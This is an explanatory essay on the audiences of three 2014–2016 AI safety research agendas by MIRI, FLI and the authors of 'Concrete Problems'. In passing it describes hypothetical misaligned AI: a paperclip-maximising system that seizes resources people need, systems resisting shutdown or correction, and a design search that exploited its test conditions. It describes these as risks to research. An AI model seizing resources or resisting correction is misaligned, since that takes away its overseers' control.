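# Who the AI safety research agendas of 2015–2016 were written for

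## The three documents and how to tell whom they addressed

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their designers did not intend. Between December 2014 and the middle of 2016, three groups each published a list of problems for AI safety researchers to work on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, issued a technical agenda. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, released an open letter together with a paper on research priorities. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley then wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The groups' own statements about their readers only partly fit the common and convenient view that MIRI wrote for a small dedicated team, FLI wrote for academic AI researchers, and "Concrete Problems" addressed industry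 laboratories.

### The field in 2014

Hardly anyone worked on AI safety full time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the area in 2015 while deciding whether to fund it. Its review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that the risks received very little attention from dedicated researchers, and that very little of that attention came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. The review gives budgets but no head count. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that worked on threats to humanity in general, including AI, had about £700,000 for 2013. At $100,000 a person, a million dollars pays for ten people. The other organisations in the review, including FLI, were too new to have a figure.

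The book at the centre of the debate was *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He argues that once machines can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person, they might far surpass human ability very quickly. The first system to do so could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and its objectives might not match human interests. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, even a system with a harmless-looking aim would have reason to take what people need to live. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory and converts the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Such a machine may understand its makers perfectly well and still pursue the goal they wrote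 down instead of the one they had in mind.

The step about speed goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that a machine clever enough to improve its own design could start an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which each version builds a better one. In the MIRI agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) repeat Bostrom's view that this is especially likely if the system can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

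People who expect an intelligence explosion often also assume that a single project will build the first system able to improve itself, while everyone else is still behind. The alternative is gradual progress across an industry, with many firms releasing many systems and learning from failures. A writer who expects a single project would want to persuade its future members and whoever supplies their theory, while one who expects gradual progress would have thousands of engineers to persuade.

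Many AI researchers were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Their main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the FLI priorities, quotes one subgroup's finding of "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The same panellists wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, so their scepticism did not extend to safety work in general.

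Others objected to the quality of the discussion. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) agreed with critics that talk of extreme scenarios can produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Some researchers took the concerns as an attack on their own work. Russell and colleagues report that people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". The vocabulary probably also put some readers off. One commenter on *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled finding terms like "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI silly, which made the scenarios seem implausible. This is only one reader's recollection, but it is consistent with the other objections.

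Open Philanthropy's staff looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, approached senior computer scientists, and were largely unconvinced by what they found. They agreed with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who complained that critics kept rebutting the idea of conscious machines with negative emotions, when the worry was about machines that faithfully carry out a badly specified objective. Open Philanthropy was not neutral, since its two main advisers on the topic were Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who went on to co-write Concrete Problems.

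### Chronology and authorship

The sequence began in December 2014 with MIRI's blog post *Our new technical research agenda overview* and the report it introduced, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In a note dated 15 July 2016, MIRI added that the report would appear in a Springer anthology under a new title, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI changed the title to help distinguish the report from a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (Taylor et al., 2016), which it planned to work on in parallel.

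| Date | Document | Authors and employers | Place of publication | Request to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014, later revised | MIRI agenda | Soares and Fallenstein, both at MIRI | MIRI technical report; Springer anthology, 2017 | Put significant effort into aligning superintelligence as soon as possible; six topics to start on |
| January 2015 | FLI open letter and FLI priorities | Russell and colleagues: Russell (UC Berkeley), Dewey (FHI, Oxford), Tegmark (MIT; president of FLI) | FLI website; *AI Magazine*, winter 2015; the preprint server arXiv, February 2016 | Expand research that makes AI robust and beneficial, in computer science, law, economics and other fields |
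| June 2016 | Concrete Problems | Amodei and colleagues: Amodei, Olah and Mané (Google Brain), Schulman (OpenAI), Steinhardt (Stanford), Christiano (UC Berkeley) | arXiv | Run experiments on five practical problems |
| 2016 | MIRI's machine-learning agenda | Taylor et al., for MIRI | MIRI technical report | Work on eight research areas, many already of interest to machine-learning researchers |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), dates from January 2015, although its current page on the FLI website is dated 28 October 2015. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the signing on the same website on 11 January 2015 and listed press coverage by the BBC, CNBC and The Verge, among others. The October date probably marks a later change to the site. FLI has evidently updated the letter's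 page in pieces, since it also gives two totals for signatures, 11,251 at the top and "over 8,000" further down.

### Five signs of an audience

A document's intended audience is the people its authors wanted to act on it. This group can be much smaller than the group able to read it. Five signs help identify the intended audience: what the authors said about their readers, where they published, what knowledge they assumed, which works they cited, and what they wanted the reader to do.

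Authors' own statements are the most direct evidence of whom they addressed, but also the easiest to overinterpret. The web page for MIRI's agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, presents the open problems as "a guide for researchers eager to do early work on AI alignment", who would need no persuading. The abstract of the book version (Soares and Fallenstein, 2017) describes problems "that we think AI scientists could work on", a far larger group. This wider claim predates the anthology. A December 2014 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, described the paper as "written predominantly for a technical audience, including AI scientists", and directed effective altruists to its fifth section, where Soares and Fallenstein explain their choice of topics.

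The place of publication shows whom the authors expected to reach. MIRI sent readers who wanted to discuss its agenda to LessWrong, a forum whose regulars had been arguing about superintelligence for years. In *MIRI's technical research agenda*, Soares (2014) offered to answer questions there. Russell and his co-authors published in *AI Magazine*, which AAAI produces for its members, so their article reached AI researchers who had never visited such a forum. A preprint on arXiv is weaker evidence of the intended readers, since machine-learning researchers of every kind post and read papers there.

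The knowledge a paper assumes its readers have is harder to adjust for show. Among their ideas for limiting an agent's side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggest a "reward autoencoder", which would make it easy for an observer to infer an agent's goal from its actions, and say that "standard autoencoding techniques" might achieve this. They do not explain that an autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. They also assume readers know reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward, and much of the paper depends on this method. Readers who have trained such systems will not notice the missing explanations, but a lawyer or a logician would be lost without them.

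How a paper uses a source is better evidence of its intended readers than whether it cites the source at all. All three groups cite a 1994 paper in which the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that the public would reject autonomous agents if their makers lacked "some credible means of making them safe". Russell and colleagues use the warning to support their point that the field must make its products safe if it wants them accepted. Soares and Fallenstein ask instead what happens if society fails to reject unsafe systems. Amodei and colleagues include the paper in a survey of earlier calls for safety work and add that it deals mainly with classical planning, an older branch of AI. The first use suits readers who care about their profession's standing, the second suits readers already worried about catastrophe, and the third helps machine-learning researchers judge how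 close the old work is to their own.

The request to the reader is often the most specific sign of whom a document addressed. For example, Amodei and colleagues propose training a speech-recognition system on a standard dataset so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right on noisy or accented speech. Almost nobody except people who already build speech systems could start on this at once.

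When these signs conflict, as MIRI's two descriptions of its readers suggest they can, assumed knowledge and the request deserve the most weight. An author can easily welcome every scientist in an abstract, but a reader who cannot follow the mathematics, or who has no models to train, cannot do the work. An author's employer is not one of the signs. Half of the people who wrote Concrete Problems worked at Google Brain, but they could have been writing for colleagues in industry, for graduate students, or for both.

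### Why an audience is not a belief

The three documents list different problems, but it is doubtful that these lists show what their authors feared about AI. The MIRI agenda focuses on superintelligence, the FLI priorities cover many concerns, and Concrete Problems deals with robot accidents. Yet the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories to the open letter includes Soares and Fallenstein from the MIRI agenda, Russell and Dewey from the FLI priorities, and Christiano and Steinhardt from Concrete Problems. All six endorsed the statement that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important, timely and possible today.

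Signing so broad a text is only weak evidence of a person's views. Open Philanthropy's staff could not tell how far the signatories meant to back research on losing control of advanced AI. They did record a more specific view from Amodei, who suggested to them that advanced AI in the hands of governments, such as a system that managed a country's military strategy, might be among the most understudied and serious risks. Concrete Problems gives one line to the deliberate misuse of AI to attack people, in a list of related topics near the end. Amodei may have changed his mind in the year between. More probably, he and his co-authors said so little about the subject because they were writing about accidents, for people who train models and could not run experiments on military risks. Their list also looks very different from MIRI's concerns, but not because they were unaware of those concerns,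 since Amodei and Steinhardt had met MIRI's staff in 2013 to discuss the institute's strategy.

Beliefs about AI affect the choice of audience, so the two are hard to separate. Two lists may differ because their readers differ, because their authors disagree about AI, or because that disagreement led the authors to write for different readers. We can't tell which from the texts alone, but sometimes we can from what an author said elsewhere. In the LessWrong discussion of the agenda, Soares told a commenter that he did not think modern practical systems were close enough to general intelligence for practical work on them to have a high chance of being relevant later. That belief about AI would have pushed him towards theory whoever his readers were.

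## MIRI's agenda and the case for a few specialists

MIRI's case for relying on a few specialists starts from the prediction that ordinary AI research could produce smarter-than-human systems without producing the theory that would make them safe. Someone would then have to work out that theory in advance. In 2014 hardly anyone was trying, so a handful of extra people could make up a large share of the world's effort.

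### Why theory would have to come first

Soares and Fallenstein do not trust testing to show that a very intelligent system is safe. They cite a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell about a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by random variation and selection. It was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. A smarter-than-human system could find many more such shortcuts, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

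Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a formal understanding of both exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Work on the second can't begin until the system exists, but they think theorists can start on the first right away.

Their model for this kind of progress is computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position doesn't determine the next move in the way that each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that examines every possible continuation and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can examine them all, but a programmer who knows what the ideal player would do can judge whether a shortcut comes close to it, and Poe had no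 such standard.

AI researchers might develop the equivalent theory for general intelligence in the normal course of their work, and Soares and Fallenstein accept that theory has often come before application. But they worry that a flawed theory may be good enough to build with. They illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning against an exact copy of itself treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, although the copy will certainly make the same move and mutual cooperation would pay more. Engineers could build a very capable system that reasons this way and never have a practical reason to correct it. If that is right, they could finish the system without the missing theory, even though people would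 need that theory to trust it.

Soares and Fallenstein also consider whether their work might prove irrelevant. They reply that wasted effort would be a small loss compared with needing a mature theory in a few decades and finding the field as undeveloped as it was in 2014. The same reasoning would justify almost any preparation for a catastrophe, so it can't show that these topics were the right ones.

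### What the four tests remove

In its revised agenda, MIRI restricts itself to problems that are tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment and unsafe to delegate to machines.

A tractable problem is one that researchers can make progress on immediately. This rules out most of the work eventually needed to align a real system, because nobody can fit safety measures to a design that doesn't exist. It also rules out most of ethics. Soares and Fallenstein label fourteen open problems in the text "technical" and only one "philosophical", the problem of how to act when uncertain about what one ought to do.

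The requirement that a problem be uncrowded rules out program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Soares and Fallenstein call verification techniques "absolutely crucial" to extremely reliable programs, but omit them mainly because "a vibrant community" already studies them. That is a sensible reason when deciding where a few additional people would make the most difference, but it would not justify leaving a crucial field off a list meant for the whole of computer science.

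MIRI calls research "focused" if it helps people design aligned systems in particular, rather than intelligent systems in general. Of MIRI's requirements, this is the one that the agenda's own topics meet least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein report that some people find decision theory and logical uncertainty more like "generic theoretical AI research" than work on alignment. They concede that progress on these topics could help anyone who builds intelligent systems, but claim that it would help the builders of aligned systems far more. They support this claim with the chess analogy, but have no example of such theory having already made a system safer. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015), which described the selection to readers of FLI's website, left this requirement off its list, possibly for lack of space. The post carries Soares's name, but its introduction credits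 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director.

The rule about delegation excludes computer vision and natural language processing, two of the busiest areas of machine learning. Almost any intelligent system would have a reason to improve its own eyesight, so a capable automated engineer could finish that work, but a system with the wrong goal has no such reason to correct that goal. Other tasks are unsafe to delegate because nobody can yet state them properly. Engineers could ask a machine for better approximations to Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, because they know the rule. Before anyone had invented probability theory, they could only have asked for "good ways" to revise their confidence, with no way to check the answer. These arguments matter only to a reader who expects machines to take over much of AI research, since anyone who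 expected people to keep doing it would have little reason to leave out vision and language.

### The six topics

The table lists the topics that remained, with the fields from which Soares and Fallenstein draw most of their methods and references.

| Topic | Central question | Fields the agenda draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent? | Theory of computation, algorithmic probability |
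| Decision theory | What would have happened if a deterministic agent had acted differently? | Philosophical decision theory, game theory |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that a reasoner has had no time to prove or refute? | Mathematical logic, probability theory |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself? | Mathematical logic |
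| Error tolerance | What kind of reasoning would lead an agent to accept correction? | Utility theory |
| Value specification | How can a system learn what its operators value? | Machine learning, moral philosophy |

The first four topics concern an agent that reliably pursues some goal, whatever that goal is. Soares and Fallenstein gave this challenge the most space because it had the most questions that someone could start on. The space each challenge gets is therefore a poor guide to which dangers they thought greatest.

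The work on world-models starts from an ideal predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It receives one bit of data at a time, considers every computer program that could be producing the bits, and gives simpler programs more weight. But Solomonoff's predictor is outside the world it observes, while a real machine runs on hardware inside it. The machine therefore needs to consider only worlds that contain it, but nobody knew how to define that set or how to measure simplicity within it. It is also hard to connect an agent's goals to its world-model. A designer might tell an agent to make as much diamond as possible and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. The agent must find those atoms in its own model of the world, which may be based on quantum mechanics and not have atoms among its basic parts.

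Ordinary probability theory does not account for logical uncertainty. It can describe a reasoner who doesn't know which machine is inside a box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine's design also knows everything the design implies. No real reasoner knows all of that about a complicated machine. Logicians had begun to address this by assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program could even approximate them.

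Value specification is the topic closest to machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein imagine training a system on many examples of happy people, labelled "good", and of people suffering needlessly, labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits the examples may be that people value human-shaped objects that look happy, and the system might then build crowds of smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein would like a system that identifies ambiguities in its examples and asks its operators about them. A machine-learning researcher could recognise this as an extension of familiar work, but would reach it only after many pages of logic and decision theory.

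### The Löbian obstacle

Vingean reflection takes its name from Vernor Vinge, a writer and computer scientist who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. An AI system that improves itself by designing a successor has the same difficulty. It can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. Instead, it has to judge the successor's way of reasoning as a whole.

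Soares and Fallenstein study this problem in formal logic, where high confidence means having a proof. Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that includes the usual axioms for whole numbers. The first agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. For any possible action b of the successor, let P be the sentence "if the successor does b, the result is safe", and let □P be the sentence "T proves P".

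1. The first agent knows the successor's design, so it can prove that the successor will do b only if □P is true.
2. Before it builds the successor, it has to establish P itself.
3. To get from □P to P, it needs to prove □P → P, meaning that if T proves this sentence, the sentence is true.

Step 3 fails, even though the first agent already relies on T for its own decisions. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if T proves □P → P, meaning that P is true if T proves it, then T also proves P. The first agent would therefore have to prove separately that each of the successor's actions is safe, which it cannot do for a smarter successor. If T could prove □P → P for every sentence P, it would also prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

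The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Soares and Fallenstein use to explain the obstacle. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □P → P. If we add to T the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. T fails to prove P exactly when adding this assumption causes no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

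An agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor with a weaker system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then have to reason from weaker axioms than the one before, so this is a poor basis for repeated self-improvement.

Soares and Fallenstein admit that the Löbian obstacle may look like an artefact of formal logic, since practical agents would rely more on probabilities than on proofs. They answer that many of the same difficulties had turned up in early attempts to combine logic with probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and a research fellow there, had rated the problem lower in October 2013, when he and Muehlhauser discussed the institute's strategy with Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the edited transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky told them that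 the obstacle was "not a big obstacle to AI" and might never arise in a real system. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy" and other people could work on it, which was true of very few problems in the area. This is direct evidence that the need to find work for other people affected what MIRI studied. However, the discussion took place fourteen months before the agenda, and Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, may have thought the obstacle more important than Yudkowsky did.

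A reader could start on the Löbian obstacle with pencil and paper after a good course in mathematical logic that covered formal proof, the axioms of arithmetic and Gödel's theorems. A computer might help with some related work, such as that of Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who wrote programs that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving facts about each other's source code. None of this requires a dataset or experience training neural networks, and most people with that experience would have had to study logic first. Few university courses teach the combination of abilities that MIRI hoped to find in a recruit. When MIRI (2016) took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Jessica Taylor described the ideal recruit as someone who can turn parts of "thorny philosophical problems" into mathematics. Soares added that such a person would have a view of how to solve the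 whole alignment problem.

### Can safety theory run ahead of the machines?

When Soares announced the agenda on LessWrong, a commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. The commenter thought that safety and capability had to develop together, so MIRI might have to follow capabilities work or take part in it. The commenter had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

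Soares agreed that a prototype would be valuable, but replied that no prototype of a generally intelligent system existed and that it would be imprudent to neglect safety until one did. He also pointed to chess, where Shannon's theory was a great advance on Poe's confusion even though it did not provide a practical program.

Another reader preferred the example of bridges and aircraft, where engineers who knew the basic laws of physics still had to experiment because materials and air flow behaved in ways the theory hadn't predicted. Soares agreed that researchers would need experiments both before and after the theory. He claimed only that the study of general intelligence still lacked basic concepts, and that people need to understand the relevant physics before they try to build a 747.

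The reader then argued that the human brain is a collection of learned rules of thumb that is generally intelligent without solving any of the agenda's problems, and asked why a machine should need the solutions. Soares thought that people probably could build general intelligence by piling up rules of thumb, but that it would be very hard to give such a system the right values. He also argued that anyone who can build an intelligent system with limited computing power should be able to explain how to build one with unlimited power, which is an easier problem, and said he had seen no such explanation that would work reliably.

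Soares has a good answer to anyone who would do nothing until the machines arrive, but a weaker one to the worry that theorists working without machines will develop the wrong theory. Chess has fixed rules, so Shannon knew what problem his ideal player had to solve. The post on FLI's website that carries Soares's name offers two other precedents. The computer scientist Butler Lampson studied covert channels, hidden routes by which programs can leak information, two decades before anyone observed them in the wild. Others designed algorithms for quantum computers long before anyone had built a large one. These are better examples because the theorists had no finished system to examine. But they did know the principles on which the systems would work, whereas in 2014 nobody knew the principles on which general intelligence would work.

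At the October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He thought that people who put safety first would build something very different. If he was right, MIRI's theory might not fit the system that was likely to arrive first, and would be useful mainly to a project that chose to build a different kind of system.

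### Whom MIRI expected to do the work

Yudkowsky was counting on a project of that kind. According to MIRI's transcript, he told the others that he had never held out much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its system safe. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start, and to care about it far more than the people on any AI project did in 2013. The project didn't have to be in "MIRI's basement". Meanwhile, he wanted to gather a community of people who would do the research themselves rather than influence somebody else.

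Steinhardt thought this plan could require much more outreach. The later in a system's development safety can be added, the more technical work safety researchers have to do beforehand. Building safety in from the beginning takes less technical work, but someone has to persuade the developers early. Yudkowsky's plan avoided this outreach only if a sufficiently concerned project appeared without much persuasion.

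The agenda's wording also assumes a single decisive system. The revised version refers to "the target AI system" and its forerunners, and recommends research that would help people build "a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". MIRI warns that total control over a superintelligent system could give "a small few" unprecedented power. It does expect competition, since the December 2014 version mentions "teams" with incentives to cut corners, but it doesn't discuss the possibility that many firms will release such systems and learn from one another's failures.

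MIRI also tried to engage academics. Muehlhauser told the meeting that he saw this as a large part of his daily work, and Yudkowsky had recently lectured at MIT. MIRI also ran research workshops, and one in November 2012 had produced a theory of probability and logic that Paul Christiano, later a co-author of Concrete Problems, was still developing. Muehlhauser said MIRI had moved from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013 partly because technical work got a better response from academics and attracted more of the extremely intelligent people he wanted.

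The participants disagreed more about which academics to approach. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues in AI and less on whichever academics happened to take an interest. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. The agenda took the opposite approach and cites many logicians and decision theorists.

They also differed over how much work a problem needed before outsiders could take it up. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought this happened too rarely to rely on, and that MIRI would have to get a problem 50 or 80 percent solved before handing it to anyone else. The agenda falls somewhere between these positions. Its fourteen technical problems are short questions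 in English, and most come with a reference to a longer paper, often by MIRI's researchers, that contains the formal work so far.

MIRI had considered addressing a wider group. In a January 2014 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that the institute's cultural distance from other researchers was perhaps a bigger problem than the difficulty of its arguments. He would have begun with the harm that badly engineered systems cause and the growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about the framing. MIRI's leadership therefore already knew of this alternative, and that at least one computer scientist thought it would work better, when the agenda opened with superintelligence eleven months later.

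The description "written for a small team" is therefore only half right, because MIRI expected few people to do the work, but the agenda was not meant only for its own staff. MIRI added Soares and Fallenstein to its research staff in 2014 and four more people in 2015, and by October 2016 it planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers. In the question session that month, Soares told MIRI's supporters that there were a few types of important research that academia and industry "won't do by default", and that he would think the institute less important if someone convinced him otherwise. The agenda's introduction and closing discussion argue that the problem matters and that work on it should begin as soon as possible, which a team that already agreed with MIRI would not have needed to hear. Soares and Fallenstein close with a "call to arms", a phrase they take from Weld and Etzioni's appeal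 to computer scientists, and ask for significant effort on aligning superintelligence whether or not it follows their own path. That fits the technical audience, including AI scientists, in the Effective Altruism Forum notice. The people who could act on the six topics were mathematically trained researchers anywhere, most of whom had never worked for MIRI. They were few because of the skills the work required, and MIRI hoped to hire some of them.

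Karnofsky thought that even this was far too small. He argued in 2013 that the problem was too hard for any team Yudkowsky could train, and had to become "a field like string theory", with many brilliant academics working on it independently. Yudkowsky said he would like this plan better if he could see how everyone might learn to build a safe AGI without someone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. He estimated that 90 percent of the work was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing that work would also help careless builders. This is a better reason to prefer a few specialists than his doubts about academics' ability, which the others thought he had based on a field that hardly existed yet. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often after a government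 took control of it. Soares and Fallenstein accepted some of the risk that worried Yudkowsky when they published a list of problems whose solutions, they said, could help anyone build intelligent machines.

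## The FLI priorities and the case for the whole academic field

In 2013 Karnofsky told MIRI that AI safety needed many brilliant academics working on it independently. The Future of Life Institute tried to recruit such academics in January 2015, when it asked researchers in computer science, economics, law and philosophy to treat AI safety as part of their own subjects. Before the end of the year it was paying some of them to work on it.

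### Why safety would need established researchers

Most people who build AI systems learn the subject in university departments. Their teachers decide which problems are worth a doctorate, review papers and award grants. If safety becomes an ordinary part of AI research, students will learn it with the rest of the subject, and a separate safety group won't have to win over builders one project at a time.

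Russell and colleagues wanted a change of this kind. They observe that AI researchers had concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and present work on the benefits to society as a significant expansion of the field. They also call it the duty of AI researchers to ensure that AI's future impact is beneficial, which makes it hard for their colleagues to leave this work to others.

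Some of the problems lie outside computer science. Russell and colleagues point out that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of thanks. Engineers can't settle who is liable for the deaths that remain. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted AI experts to work on such questions with lawyers, economists, policymakers and philosophers. He directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity.

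Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, showed how an established researcher might adopt the subject. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he divided the history of AI into stages. Early researchers worked on "known knowns" such as chess, where the program has complete information. From the 1980s they used probabilities to handle "known unknowns". His own new project would deal with "unknown unknowns", the things a system's designers had not anticipated. His account makes safety the next step in a history that AI researchers already regard as theirs. Dietterich was helping to announce his own grant, so he had reason to sound enthusiastic, but he did not have to describe the work as a continuation of his field.

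This strategy needs time because a discipline changes slowly. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that, according to most experts and surveys, human-level AI was at least decades away, but he thought people would need all of that time and should start at once because the challenges would get harder if they waited. Anyone who expected human-level AI within a few years would have had less reason to begin with professors and their future students.

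### The conference and the open letter

In January 2015, FLI brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks and discussion called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the whole event, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The open letter and the research priorities were the event's main written results.

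János Kramár and Richard Mallah, who both worked with FLI, had a large part in the first draft of the priorities. Conference participants then contributed, and the published version thanks eighteen people for their comments. They include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo, the autonomous weapons researcher Heather Roff, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. Russell and his co-authors could therefore check most parts of the list with someone from the field that part was meant for.

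Russell and colleagues' short letter recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and refers to "potential pitfalls" without naming one. When *AI Magazine* printed it in the winter 2015 issue, an editor's note counted nearly 7,000 signatures. The arXiv version of the priorities gives over 8,000, and FLI's website now lists 11,251. These totals are a poor measure of support among AI researchers, because anyone could sign. The magazine's editor found journalists, filmmakers and health-care professionals among the signatories.

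The first five signatories included the president of AAAI, a former AAAI president, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), were listed soon after. A hesitant academic could see from these names that signing would not look eccentric.

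The letter may also have influenced a donor. On 15 January, four days after FLI announced the signing, CSER (2015) reported that Elon Musk was giving $10 million for a research programme that FLI would run. FLI credits the letter for the donation, and quotes Musk as saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But Musk had signed the letter and attended the conference, so he may have needed little persuading.

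### From labour markets to self-improving machines

Russell and colleagues divide their priorities into short-term and long-term ones, starting with economics in the short term. They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and whether the gains will go mainly to people who are already rich. They also ask which policies would help people who no longer need to work, since unemployment is closely linked to unhappiness and isolation. Standard measures of national income might also need replacing if they fail to capture the benefits and harms of a heavily automated economy.

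The next topics, in law and ethics, include liability for self-driving cars, privacy, the professional duties of computer scientists, and how a vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. The questions about autonomous weapons are especially detailed. A lawyer might ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and a political scientist might ask whether they would make governments more willing to fight. A ban would also require a definition of autonomy precise enough to enforce.

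The last short-term part is about computer science, and so is the entire long-term half. Economists and lawyers therefore have plenty to study in existing technology but no section of their own on machines that surpass people. This is odd in a document that calls its subject interdisciplinary "by necessity", because such machines would presumably raise the largest economic and legal questions.

Russell and colleagues justify the long-term half on the grounds that few researchers would confidently call the probability of building AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks negligible. They do not predict that anyone will build it, and they compare the research to fire insurance, which a homeowner buys without expecting a fire. As a warning against confident denials, they cite Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought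 of the nuclear chain reaction.

One famous mistake shows that experts can be wrong, but not how often, and many confident predictions of new technology have also failed. The comparison with insurance is incomplete too, because a fire policy pays if the house burns down, whereas early AI safety research might turn out to be useless when advanced systems arrive. A small probability of disaster justifies the spending only if the research has a reasonable chance of helping.

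### Verification, validity, security and control

Both halves of the computer science programme use the same four headings, each for a different way in which an AI system can fail.

| Area | What researchers want to know | Short-term work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Prove that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Prove things about systems that repeatedly modify themselves |
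| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Decide what good behaviour means in each application | Teach very capable systems what people value |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Remove exploitable bugs; detect intrusions | Build "containers" for systems that may misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Hand control between a vehicle and its driver | Design systems that do not resist shutdown |

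Verification was the most mature of these areas. Programmers had already produced seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware) with a mathematical proof that it matches its specification. Russell and colleagues hoped to verify AI agents similarly by dividing an agent into modules, such as one that predicts and one that learns, and combining guarantees about each module into a guarantee about the whole. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook also divides agents into such modules, so many AI researchers had known this design since they were students.

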